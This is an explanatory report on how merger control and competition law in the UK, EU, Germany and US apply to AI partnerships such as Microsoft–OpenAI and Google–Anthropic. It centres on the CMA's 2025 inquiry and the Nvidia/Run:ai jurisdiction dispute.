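# Merger control over AI partnerships and the regulation of frontier-model development

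## AI partnerships and merger control: the background

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one takes more money and computing power than most young companies can raise, so the developers of these models have made deals with much larger firms. Microsoft backs OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In these deals, known as AI partnerships, the larger company supplies money and compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models). In return it gets a financial stake and a large customer for its cloud business, but it does not buy the developer outright.

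Merger control is a competition authority's power to review deals that bring companies under common control or otherwise reduce competition, and to change or block them. It is normally used for takeovers and fits partnerships less well. Since late 2023, the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the European Commission and the French authority have all looked into AI partnerships. It is much less clear whether a competition authority could change who builds frontier models, how fast they build them and how governments regulate them.

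Authorities care about these partnerships in large part because the partners also compete. FTC staff noted in January 2025 that each of the three cloud companies develops its own AI models. Google is the clearest example, because it owns one frontier developer and holds a stake in another. It bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and that team now builds the Gemini models.

### Why developers need partners

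Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, on which companies can build many products. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable ones tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several can. Most of the cost of a frontier model is a very large fixed cost for compute, data and talent, which the developer pays before anyone uses the model. Serving each additional user then costs little, so the average cost falls as use grows. Scarce inputs and first-mover advantages also favour concentration. The paper leaves open whether the market will settle on a single producer or a handful, and predicts intense competition behind the frontier.

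The fixed cost has grown quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and that he expected $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026, in an interview cited in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). At least one company in the study believed that only a few companies could surpass the best models of the day, and that partnerships with cloud providers were an important way to get enough compute to stay ahead. That company had an interest in such deals, but it wrote this in internal documents, which are somewhat better evidence than a press release.

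Some of the compute was also available only from the companies that designed the chips. In January 2025, developers could not buy the AI chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft design and could only rent time on them through those companies' clouds.

### What a partnership contains

Much of what outsiders know about the contracts comes from the same FTC study. In January 2024 the Commission ordered the five companies in the three partnerships to hand over their agreements and related internal documents. Staff worked from what the companies had provided by that September, and some terms have changed since. Staff also anonymised much of this material, so readers often learn that "at least one" partnership had a certain clause, but not which one.

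The partner invests in exchange for equity or a right to a share of profits. The equity does not always carry voting rights. Amazon and Google both hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, according to press reports that FTC staff cite. The partnerships also include revenue-sharing, which can cover what the developer earns from its own API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.

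The developer promises to spend a large part of the investment on the partner's cloud, so that money returns to the partner. FTC staff call this circular spending. It limits what the partner can lose, since the data centres remain if the developer fails. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the capacity or use it itself. One company has said publicly that separate teams decide on the investment and negotiate the cloud contract. But staff got the impression from the documents that several companies treated the two as linked, and one partner listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the deal.

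The developer's main gain is compute, some of it at discounts much larger than certain advertised ones. It is hard to tell how generous these discounts are, because staff did not collect the prices that cloud companies negotiate privately with other large customers. The developer also gets engineering support and a way to reach the partner's cloud customers.

Exclusive supply ties the developer to one partner's cloud for its compute, or for selling its models. A parity clause is less restrictive. In at least one partnership, such a clause barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud, and from keeping a substantially better model for its own customers.

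Licensing can bring the partner's roles as investor and rival into conflict. Several partnerships gave the partner access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code, in some cases with a right to commercialise it. One partner saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At least one planned to train its own models on the developer's outputs. Staff also transfer knowledge, and one company described engineers placed inside the other firm as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical information. Partners see commercial data too, including revenue, customer numbers and plans for future compute. One valued this data as a "multi-year crystal ball" for deciding what infrastructure to build.

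The partner's formal power over the developer's decisions is often modest by comparison. An agreement may give the partner a board seat, a right to be consulted or advance notice of important decisions. FTC staff found that these rights varied in how much partners used them and how much they could affect daily business. But a partner with no vote can still have strong influence over a developer that depends on it for compute. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA therefore considered the supply of compute and the rights to OpenAI's technology alongside Microsoft's investment and its role in governance.

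### The four steps of merger control

Merger review procedures differ between countries, but the main steps are much the same everywhere: jurisdiction, harm, remedy and appeal. The British process is a convenient example, and the CMA's *Mergers* (2025) describes the first three steps in plain terms.

A merger authority has jurisdiction over a deal only if the buyer gains some degree of control over the other company. In UK law, the ability to materially influence that company's policy is enough. The deal must also meet one of several size tests. The simplest requires the target to have a UK turnover of at least £100 million, and another requires the two companies together to supply more than 25% of some good or service.

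Turnover can understate an AI company's importance. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, describes the chipmaker Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI with annual revenue of $150 million. The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have EU-wide turnover above €250 million, so it would not normally examine this purchase.

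Authorities also have to find out about a deal. In Britain, companies choose whether to notify the CMA, whose staff scan the news for unreported deals. US law requires companies to report certain large deals before completing them, but many deals fall outside this requirement. In an earlier study, the FTC counted 616 transactions from 2010 to 2019 that five large technology companies did not have to report.

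Once it has jurisdiction, the authority has to decide whether the deal harms competition. The British test is a "substantial lessening of competition". The CMA's *Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026) describe competition as rivalry to win customers over time, through innovation and quality as well as price. Officials form a theory of harm, a specific hypothesis about how the deal could weaken that rivalry, and compare the market with and without the deal. No fixed market share determines the outcome, and a deal can harm competition even if the two companies sell different things. For example, a cloud company with enough control over a developer might keep that developer's models from rival clouds. This is one form of foreclosure, which means harming rivals by denying or worsening their access to something they need.

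This judgement is hard for partnerships because they plausibly do both good and harm. In the OpenAI case, the CMA accepted that partnerships can increase innovation and efficiency, but warned that incumbents can use them to quash competitive threats.

At phase 1 the CMA has 40 working days to decide whether there is a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition. If it finds one, and the companies offer nothing that resolves the concern, the case moves to phase 2. An independent group of three to five people then has 24 weeks, with up to eight more in special circumstances, to decide whether a substantial lessening of competition is more likely than not.

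If the answer is yes, a remedy follows, which may require the companies to sell part of the merged business or make a binding commitment about their behaviour. As a last resort, the group can block the deal, or unwind it if it is already complete. These outcomes are rare, and most CMA investigations end at phase 1 with no remedy. The CMA cites the Furman report, a 2019 review of digital competition, which found that the five largest digital firms made over 400 acquisitions worldwide in the ten years to 2018 and that no authority blocked any of them. Concerned by that record, the CMA revised its guidelines partly to guard against intervening too little.

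Companies can then go to court. In Britain the specialist court is the Competition Appeal Tribunal, whose judgments also bind later cases. It has held, for instance, that every theory of harm faces the same standard of evidence. The CMA therefore does not need extra proof when a market's future is uncertain, which helps it in a field like AI. Companies can also contest a regulator's jurisdiction, as Nvidia has done over the European Commission's review of its purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up that fell below the turnover threshold. Bologa expects the EU court to rule in December 2026.

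The British procedure is about to change. According to a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss, *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes*, ministers want to replace the independent groups with sub-committees of the CMA's board and to put narrower tests of jurisdiction in statute. In May 2026, the government said it would introduce a bill to give the board a role in these decisions, as Menon (2026) reported in *Overhaul of UK CMA's panel system outlined in Competition Reform Bill*.

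### Other powers over the same companies

Merger control reviews deals, while conduct rules govern how a company uses its power, however it acquired it. In a merger inquiry, the US Department of Justice is asking whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face might close off a channel through which open models reach their users. The FTC's reported inquiry into Arm involves no acquisition. Bologa writes that it examines whether Arm is exploiting its control of essential processor designs while it competes in data-centre chips. A British example of a conduct inquiry is the CMA's investigation into whether Microsoft has "strategic market status", a designation that lets the CMA write rules for how a powerful digital company behaves. Adshead (2026) covered the responses to that investigation in *The £1,100 lock-in*.

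Conduct rules also cover agreements between competitors, which private citizens can challenge in court. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports a case that four consumers brought in September 2026 under the Sherman Act, the main US statute against agreements that restrain trade. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow AI down, relying on the companies' public statements. Competition law can therefore be directly relevant to the pace of frontier development even without a merger or partnership.

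The FTC's study of the three partnerships was a market study, which gathers information. The law let the Commission compel answers without a specific enforcement purpose, and staff said they had not assessed whether anyone broke the law. Such a study cannot alter a contract, though it can lead to a case later.

Safety regulation, unlike merger control, applies because of what a model can do. Developers may have to test a frontier model for dangers or report incidents whether or not they are independent of Microsoft or Google. Vipra and Korinek similarly argued that competition authorities should keep the market open to challengers while regulators set standards for safety, privacy and reliability, because a concentrated market will not enforce these standards by itself.

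### Two kinds of regulatory treatment, and the chain between them

The "regulatory treatment" of frontier AI that a merger review might affect can therefore mean two things. It can mean the conditions that a competition authority imposes directly on a developer or its partner to protect competition, such as an order to sell a stake or a commitment to keep supplying rivals. It can also mean the AI-specific rules that legislatures and other regulators write for every company that trains a sufficiently capable model, which a competition authority can affect only indirectly.

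Officials sometimes discuss merger control and AI regulation together. In Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, Europe's top antitrust enforcer raises concerns about the need to regulate AI companies, and a senior US official says that enforcers need to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they are a problem. These remarks fall well short of evidence that a merger decision changes a safety law.

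For that to happen, the review first has to change the terms of a partnership, either because the authority orders it or because the companies expect objections and rewrite the deal themselves. The new terms then have to change how much compute the developer can get, from whom, or who may use its models. The effect has to be large enough to show across frontier development as a whole, in the number of serious developers or how fast they work. Finally, lawmakers have to respond to that change when they decide whom to regulate and how strictly.

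Any of these steps can fail. The CMA's inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI ended at jurisdiction, so it led to no order. A developer that loses one partner may find another on similar terms, in which case the review changes who pays for frontier development but not how fast it proceeds. Lawmakers may act because of an accident or an election, regardless of how many developers there are. An authority's findings can also reach a legislature without any contract changing. FTC staff, for example, wrote their report partly to inform policymakers.

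The direction of the last links is also disputed. Vipra and Korinek thought that a concentrated market could give a few companies more influence over their regulators, but also that competitive pressure could lead developers to release models sooner and spend less on safety research. If both are right, a review that kept more developers competing would reduce each company's influence over the rules but also give lawmakers more cause for concern about safety.

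## When a partnership counts as a merger

Merger review usually requires a certain degree of control and a certain size, and AI partnerships tend to meet neither condition. The partner often takes non-voting shares, and a young developer may have almost no sales when a larger company first invests in it. The tests also differ considerably between the UK, the EU, Germany and the US, so the same contract can be reviewable in the UK but not in the EU.

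### The United Kingdom

UK law recognises three levels of control. Material influence is the ability to influence a company's policy materially without deciding it. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy without a majority of votes, and full legal control normally comes with a majority. The CMA explains in its decision on Microsoft and OpenAI that it can review the acquisition of any of these levels, including a move from a lower level to a higher one. However much a partner pays, there is nothing new to review if its influence grows without reaching the next level.

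Material influence is a lower bar than the "decisive influence" that many other countries require, according to the law firm Willkie, which says it generally covers stakes of 25% or more, and smaller ones that come with something like a board seat. The CMA's guidance allows it to examine any stake of 15% or more, and smaller ones in exceptional cases. Commercial agreements can also create material influence, which matters for AI because a developer with only one source of compute has good reason to listen to its supplier even if the supplier has no voting rights.

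The CMA also has only four months to refer a deal for an in-depth investigation, counted from completion or from when the main facts became public, whichever is later. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows how this limit can restrict the CMA. The CMA believes that Microsoft gained material influence with its first investment in 2019, and Microsoft accepts this. Officials did not investigate at the time because AI was at an earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In February 2023, Microsoft sent them a briefing note on a new agreement with OpenAI, under which it invested another $10 billion. They again decided not to investigate, because Microsoft probably had material influence already and the agreement did not change that. By the time the CMA opened its inquiry in December 2023, it could have jurisdiction only if Microsoft's material influence had increased to de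 facto control.

So an authority can lose its chance to review a partnership before anyone thinks the partnership is important. Much larger investments later do not necessarily give the authority another chance.

If there is a change of control, the deal must also pass one of three main size tests, which Parliament revised with effect from January 2025:

- **Turnover:** the target has UK turnover above £100 million (previously £70 million).
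- **Share of supply:** the two companies together supply or buy at least 25% of some good or service in the UK, the deal increases that share, and at least one of them has UK turnover above £10 million.
- **Hybrid:** one company has at least 33% of the supply of some good or service and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has some connection to the UK, such as customers there.

The hybrid test is the most useful for AI partnerships, because it does not require the companies to sell the same thing. A cloud company with a third of the British cloud market could meet the test by gaining influence over a developer with very little British revenue. The CMA also has a lot of freedom to decide which good or service to measure and how to measure it.

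Businesses dislike that freedom. *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime*, by the law firm Linklaters, describes the CMA's merger jurisdiction as one of the broadest in the world. *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation*, by another law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, complains that the CMA has stretched its tests to reach deals with minimal connection to the UK.

In January 2026 the government proposed narrowing the tests in its consultation *Refining our competition regime*. The CMA can currently measure a share of supply by any criterion it thinks suitable. The proposal would limit it to value, cost, price, quantity, capacity or number of workers (A&O Shearman, *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda*). Ministers also want closed lists of the factors that can establish material influence and de facto control.

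This probably would not take many AI partnerships out of the CMA's reach. In its response, *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, the CMA supports the lists, says that they fit its current practice, and asks for no additions. It would presumably have asked for some if it expected to lose jurisdiction over cases. In *Pushing ahead further UK competition reforms to proceed under competition reform*, Norton Rose Fulbright also expects little practical difference, because the remaining factors are broad. Cleary Gottlieb considers the proposals a step in the right direction but too timid. For AI, it matters most whether a supply contract can still count towards material influence. If a closed list left out supply contracts, the CMA would find it much harder to review a partner with non-voting shares and exclusive rights to supply compute.

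The existing tests apply for now, and the timing of any change is uncertain too. The government also wants its Competition Reform Bill to clarify the tests, as it explained in *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026). At the end of October the UK government was still analysing responses to the consultation, which by then was labelled as the former Starmer government's.

### The European Union

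The EU requires more control. Under its Merger Regulation, a merger takes place when a company becomes able to exercise "decisive influence" over another on a lasting basis, through shares, contracts or any other means. Even a minority investor can have decisive influence if it can veto the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers, because the company then cannot settle its strategy without that investor. Ordinary investor protections, such as a veto over winding up the company, are not enough.

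A company's dependence on a supplier can make their partnership count as a merger, but rarely does. Under the Commission's guidance on jurisdiction, very important long-term supply agreements or credit can confer control if the supplier also has structural links to the company, such as a shareholding. A developer that could train its models only on its investor's chips for many years might fit this description. But after the Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, its competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, announced in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control on a lasting basis. The CMA later found that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI. The two findings can both be correct because EU merger law has no equivalent of material influence.

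A merger must then meet the EU's turnover thresholds. Under the main test, the companies need combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them need more than €250 million each in the EU. An alternative test lowers these figures to €2.5 billion and €100 million but also requires substantial sales in at least three member states. A large cloud company easily has enough turnover, so the result depends on the developer's EU sales. The biggest developers are more likely to have enough than they used to be. OpenAI had worldwide revenue of about $3.5 billion in 2024, by the CMA's figures, and could plausibly pass a test it would have failed in 2019. A partnership with OpenAI would still have to give the partner decisive influence to count as a merger.

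Article 22 of the Merger Regulation lets a member state ask the Commission to examine a merger below the regulation's turnover thresholds if the merger affects trade between member states and threatens competition in that state's territory. In 2021 the Commission began to encourage such requests even from countries whose own laws gave them no power over the deal. It soon applied this policy to the purchase of Grail, the developer of a blood test for cancer, by Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines. Grail had no sales in Europe and the deal fell below every national threshold, but France and several other countries referred it, and the Commission prohibited it in 2022.

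In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should not have taken the case. It held that national authorities cannot refer a merger to the Commission if they have no power to review it themselves. The Court reasoned that companies need to be able to tell in advance who will examine their deal, and that legislators can lower the thresholds if they think they are too high.

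The ruling affected an AI deal within weeks. In March 2024, Microsoft had licensed the technology of Inflection, a start-up that trained its own foundation models, and hired most of its staff. Seven member states had asked the Commission to examine the deal, but they withdrew their requests after the judgment. The Commission then dropped the matter, although it thought the deal amounted to a merger.

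The Commission has since relied on countries such as Italy, Denmark, Ireland and Sweden, whose authorities can "call in" mergers that fall below the normal thresholds. The Italian authority can do so up to six months after completion if it sees a concrete risk to competition and the companies meet a size condition. Combined worldwide turnover of €5 billion is enough, so nearly any purchase by a large technology company meets that condition. If Italy calls in a deal and then refers it to Brussels, the Commission can argue that it has complied with the Illumina judgment because the referring country had jurisdiction.

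### Germany's transaction-value test

Germany deals with small targets more predictably, by looking at the price. Its ordinary test requires one company to have German turnover above €50 million and another to have more than €17.5 million. Since 2017, a deal can also qualify when the target falls short of the lower figure, as long as the price exceeds €400 million and the target has substantial operations in Germany. Legislators were thinking of Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, which largely escaped national turnover tests because WhatsApp had a huge number of users but hardly any revenue.

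German law also covers smaller stakes than EU law. Buying 25% of a company's capital or votes counts as a merger, even if it doesn't bring control. A smaller stake counts if it gives the buyer "competitively significant influence", which is roughly comparable to material influence in the UK.

The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, has applied these rules to two of Microsoft's AI deals. In November 2023 it said Microsoft had probably gained competitively significant influence over OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI did not have substantial operations in Germany then, so Microsoft did not have to notify the investment. By 2023 ChatGPT was popular in Germany, but the authority saw no new merger in the later agreements. It said it would look again if Microsoft increased its influence.

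A year later the Bundeskartellamt examined the Inflection deal. It concluded that hiring nearly all of a start-up's staff and licensing its technology could together count as a merger, even though Microsoft had bought no shares. But Inflection also lacked substantial operations in Germany, so the authority again had no jurisdiction.

A price test therefore covers an expensive company that earns little, but not one that has no users in the country yet. Frontier developers can attract very large investments at that stage. In the OpenAI case, the German and UK authorities both thought that Microsoft had gained a reviewable level of influence in 2019, but neither could act on it by 2023.

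### Nvidia and Run:ai

The EU's General Court is now considering whether national call-in powers can get round the Illumina judgment. The case concerns Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps companies share out work among AI chips. Nvidia, the largest designer of those chips, paid $700 million, according to Verdict. Italy called in the deal and referred it to the Commission, which accepted the referral on 31 October 2024 and cleared the purchase unconditionally that December.

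Nvidia sued even though it got its approval. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (2025) summarises its arguments. Nvidia mainly argues that Article 22 does not allow a referral based on "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers", because companies cannot tell beforehand whether an authority will use them. On this view, Italy's power recreates the uncertainty that the Court of Justice objected to in Illumina. Nvidia also argues that Italy made its request too late.

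There is a fairly good reply to Nvidia's main argument. In Illumina, the Court of Justice objected to referrals by countries that had no jurisdiction, and Italy had some. The Court also invited legislators to change their thresholds, and a call-in power is one way to do that. But the Court cared about predictability as well, and a company can learn from the Italian statute only that the authority might review its deal. Nvidia's case seems stronger on the reasons behind the Illumina judgment than on the wording of Article 22.

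The court scheduled a two-day hearing for March 2026 (MLex, *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week*, 2026). The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The ruling will not affect the Run:ai purchase, but a win for Nvidia could further limit the Commission's power over small deals, as Foo reported for Reuters.

If Nvidia wins on its main argument, the Commission will probably be able to accept referrals of small deals only from countries where the deals meet a fixed threshold, such as Germany's €400 million transaction-value test. The Commission could not then review purchases of many AI start-ups. Run:ai cost far more than €400 million and still, by Nvidia's account, did not meet the thresholds of any member state. Countries with call-in powers could presumably go on reviewing such deals themselves, so a buyer might face an inquiry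 by the Italian or Danish authority instead of the Commission. National authorities could also still challenge a completed purchase as an abuse of a dominant position, which the Court of Justice allowed in its 2023 Towercast judgment, but they would first have to prove dominance.

A win on timing alone would change much less. Member states have 15 working days to request a referral, and the dispute is about when that period starts. Authorities would have to watch more closely for small AI deals and decide sooner, but they could still refer them.

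If the Commission wins, it could review almost any large company's purchase of a promising AI start-up, whatever the start-up earns. Other governments would have more reason to adopt call-in powers. Founders and investors would face more uncertainty when they sell, although a review need not lead to a prohibition or even a long delay. The Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai in less than two months, which some critics thought too quick. The Open Markets Institute's *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition* criticised the unconditional approval and described the purchase as a way for Nvidia to reinforce its dominance.

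Neither result would have much effect on typical AI partnerships. Article 22 lets member states refer only deals that count as mergers under EU law, so the buyer must still gain decisive influence. The Run:ai case matters a great deal for outright purchases of small AI companies, and may matter for deals like Inflection, but it would not let the Commission review a 15% stake in a frontier developer.

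### The United States

Under American law, whether the government can challenge a deal is a separate question from whether the companies have to report it first.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits any acquisition of stock or assets that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, even if the buyer does not gain control. In 1957 the Supreme Court applied it to a 23% stake in General Motors that the chemical company du Pont had bought some forty years earlier. The statute exempts a buyer that holds stock solely for investment and does not use it, by voting or otherwise, to lessen competition. But this exemption would be hard to claim for a stake that comes with an exclusive supply contract.

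The United States also has no four-month limit like Britain's. The FTC and the Department of Justice can challenge a completed deal, even one too small to report, as explained in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). They rarely challenge finished mergers, which are expensive and sometimes impractical to unwind.

The duty to report comes from a separate statute, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, and is much narrower. FTC analysis suggests that reportable deals make up only 15 to 20% of deal activity in the US. In 2026 a deal generally has to be reported only if it is worth more than about $134 million, and for smaller deals above that threshold, the duty also depends on the size of the companies. The companies must file a notification and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing the deal. If the agency asks for more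 information, the wait continues until they supply it, and usually for 30 days after that. The agencies generally cannot disclose these filings, so an outsider may not know whether a partner reported its investment.

Deals with frontier developers usually meet the size threshold, so the type of stake is the more important limit on the duty to report. When a buyer acquires shares, the duty covers only voting securities, meaning shares that carry a present right to vote for directors. Non-voting shares do not trigger it, and shares that convert into voting stock generally trigger it only on conversion. If the developer is a limited liability company rather than a corporation, an investor normally has to report only when it gains a right to at least half of the profits, or at least half of the assets if the company is wound up.

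Another exemption covers purchases of up to 10% of a company's voting securities "solely for the purpose of investment". The buyer must not intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions. In March 2026 the agencies asked for comments on whether to state explicitly that an investor loses this exemption if it uses its votes to influence competitive decisions. They also asked whether to change the reporting rules for deals in which a company hires another firm's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the firm.

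The notification form is in dispute. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a longer version that would have given officials more information about partnerships. It required details of people and companies able to influence decisions after the deal, supply relationships, and products not yet earning revenue. Business groups sued, and a federal court in Texas struck the new form down in February 2026. The judge called its benefits "illusory or, at least, unsubstantiated" and noted that the FTC had not named any illegal merger from the previous 46 years that the new form would have stopped.

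The FTC appealed, but the appeals court refused to restore the new form in the meantime, so companies can use the old, shorter one. In May the agencies asked that court to pause the case until the end of the year while they prepared another rule, which they hoped to propose by then, according to Mondaq's *HSR update old shorter form likely in use through at least 2026* (2026). The dispute is less important for AI partnerships than it looks, because a better form doesn't affect deals that nobody has to report. The agencies' questions about exemptions could matter more. A&O Shearman's *The HSR rollercoaster* (2026) says they could lead to potentially significant changes beyond the form.

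### One partnership under four laws

Suppose a large cloud company pays $5 billion for 15% of a developer. The shares carry no votes, and the cloud company gets no board seat or veto. The developer agrees to buy all its compute from the cloud company. The developer is a corporation with £40 million of turnover in the UK and about as much in the EU. The cloud company has a third of the British cloud market and large sales in every country concerned.

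The UK's CMA could probably review this deal, though establishing jurisdiction would take some effort. The developer's turnover of £40 million is well below the £100 million threshold, so the deal fails the turnover test. It might meet the share-of-supply test if both companies sold similar AI services in the UK. The hybrid test seems more likely to apply, because the cloud company's share of supply and turnover satisfy most of it and the developer has UK customers.

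The difficult part is showing material influence. Non-voting shares are weak evidence of it, so the CMA would have to argue that a developer with only one source of compute cannot easily defy its supplier. Without exclusivity, the deal would probably fall outside the CMA's jurisdiction. In November 2024 the CMA decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, in a partnership where Google held non-voting shares and Anthropic remained free to use other cloud providers.

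The price is roughly ten times Germany's €400 million threshold. The Bundeskartellamt would also need to establish that the developer had substantial operations in Germany. A popular chatbot could be enough, even if most of its German users paid nothing. But a 15% stake without votes or a board seat would probably not give the cloud company competitively significant influence, and German authorities have been reluctant to find such influence based on a commercial contract alone. If the stake rose to 25%, the Bundeskartellamt would no longer need to prove influence, because German law counts acquiring a quarter of the capital as a merger even when the shares carry no votes.

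The European Commission almost certainly could not review the deal as it stands, because the cloud company does not have decisive influence, unless the compute contract is so long and so hard to replace that the developer has effectively lost its independence. A veto over the developer's budget or business plan would turn the partnership into a merger under EU law. The developer's European sales would still be too low for the Commission to take the case directly, and its British sales do not count. But if the developer had enough German business to meet the transaction-value test, Germany could refer the deal under Article 22. That referral should be lawful even if Nvidia wins its case, since it would rest on a fixed threshold rather than a call-in power.

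In the US, the FTC or the Department of Justice could challenge the investment under Section 7 as soon as it closed or years later. They would have to persuade a court that it might substantially lessen competition, for example by keeping the developer's business from rival clouds. But the companies would not have to notify the agencies beforehand, because the shares are non-voting. If the same 15% stake carried ordinary voting rights, it would be too large for the 10% investment exemption, and the cloud company would have to file and wait before paying its $5 billion. If the shares were non-voting but convertible into voting shares, the company could invest at once and file only when it wanted to convert them.

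## The UK inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA's decision of 5 March 2025 on Microsoft and OpenAI is the most detailed published examination of an AI partnership. After a fifteen-month inquiry, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a great deal of influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Because that influence had not risen to control, there was no new merger to review, and the CMA did not assess whether the partnership harmed competition.

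By then the partnership was more than five years old. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, a further sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The CMA redacted the 2021 figure at the companies' request, but it gives the total for the three rounds as $13 billion, so the 2021 investment must have been about $2 billion. Each round came with new contracts. Under the first, only Microsoft could commercialise new technology from the partnership, but OpenAI gained some rights to do so in 2021. By 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute and held an exclusive licence to most of its technology, and each company paid the other a share of certain revenues.

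### Why the CMA opened the inquiry

The inquiry followed a crisis in OpenAI's management. A nonprofit, whose board then had six members, controlled the company that builds the models. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. It had not consulted Microsoft, which got less than an hour's notice of the announcement. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research laboratory. A large majority of OpenAI's staff then threatened, in a public petition, to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down. Microsoft confirmed that it would hire anyone who wanted to come. On the evening of 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Two independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined it.

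These events do not show clearly whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI's board. The board gave Microsoft, its largest investor, less than an hour's warning of the decision, which suggests that Microsoft did not control it. But four days later the board reversed the decision and agreed to its own replacement, after Microsoft's offer of jobs had made the staff's threat to resign believable.

On 8 December 2023 the CMA invited comments on whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had become a merger. It saw a reasonable chance that Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI's policy to controlling it, and that this could harm competition in the UK.

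The CMA could investigate only that last step, because the deadline for acting on the material influence Microsoft gained in 2019 had long passed. Microsoft therefore lost little by acknowledging that influence in May 2024. Officials still had to establish that Microsoft had control, which is harder to prove.

The formal inquiry lasted one day. The CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), lists its launch on 4 March 2025 and the decision on 5 March. The CMA's earlier work was preliminary, and the 40-day limit for phase 1 does not apply to such work. The CMA had also opened and closed its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral within two days, according to its *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024).

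A long preliminary stage gives officials time to read documents, but it also gives companies time to change the deal. Microsoft and OpenAI changed theirs several times, possibly even in response to the inquiry, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?*

### Investment and governance

Microsoft's formal rights over OpenAI were modest. Its voting rights gave it only the usual protections for a financial investor, and a subsidiary of the nonprofit managed OpenAI from day to day. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements did not include that right. Its profits from OpenAI were capped at a multiple of its investment, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit.

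In practice Microsoft had much more influence than these rights suggest. It was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers, and the CMA saw instances in which Microsoft used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. The decision includes two examples, but the CMA redacted the substance of both. One is from before the 2023 agreements, and the other is from a strategy document that senior Microsoft managers prepared in August 2023.

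According to a footnote in the CMA's decision, OpenAI argued in October 2024 that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights as leverage over OpenAI's planned restructuring, and so to increase its influence in other matters. The CMA classed the right as a type of financial investor protection, but added that the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence. Authorities usually treat such protections as harmless, but an investor whose consent a company badly needs can ask for something in return.

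Other evidence suggested that Microsoft's influence was limited. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. The board grew from four members to ten by January 2025, and Altman was the only member who was also an OpenAI executive. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and obtained a credit facility from a group of banks. Microsoft invested again in that round, but the CMA found that the outside money had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft.

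The CMA also used the internal documents to reconsider the events of November 2023, and concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver". The board's reasons for dismissing Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft, and Microsoft had hardly any direct contact with the directors afterwards. Microsoft was consulted about the new board only through Altman, and its views did not decide the outcome. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's help, but gave much of the credit to OpenAI's executives and staff.

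This seems a reasonable reading. The staff could threaten to leave partly because Microsoft had offered to hire them, but Microsoft could not have made them sign the petition. Still, an investor that can offer jobs to nearly all of a company's staff has a kind of power over the company that isn't set out in any shareholder agreement.

### Compute

Microsoft's supply of compute gave it a more direct way to pressure OpenAI. OpenAI had to buy dedicated supercomputers from Microsoft and use only Microsoft's cloud for the rest of its work, from training models to serving customers. Its need for compute was also growing rapidly. A developer in that position cannot train a larger model or take on many more users until its supplier provides the machines.

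The CMA found that Microsoft could use its control of compute to exert "significant pressure" on OpenAI, which could make OpenAI less inclined to act independently. The CMA redacted from the public version something Microsoft did that affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and services and to work with companies that used other clouds. It also redacted several other sources of pressure that OpenAI described.

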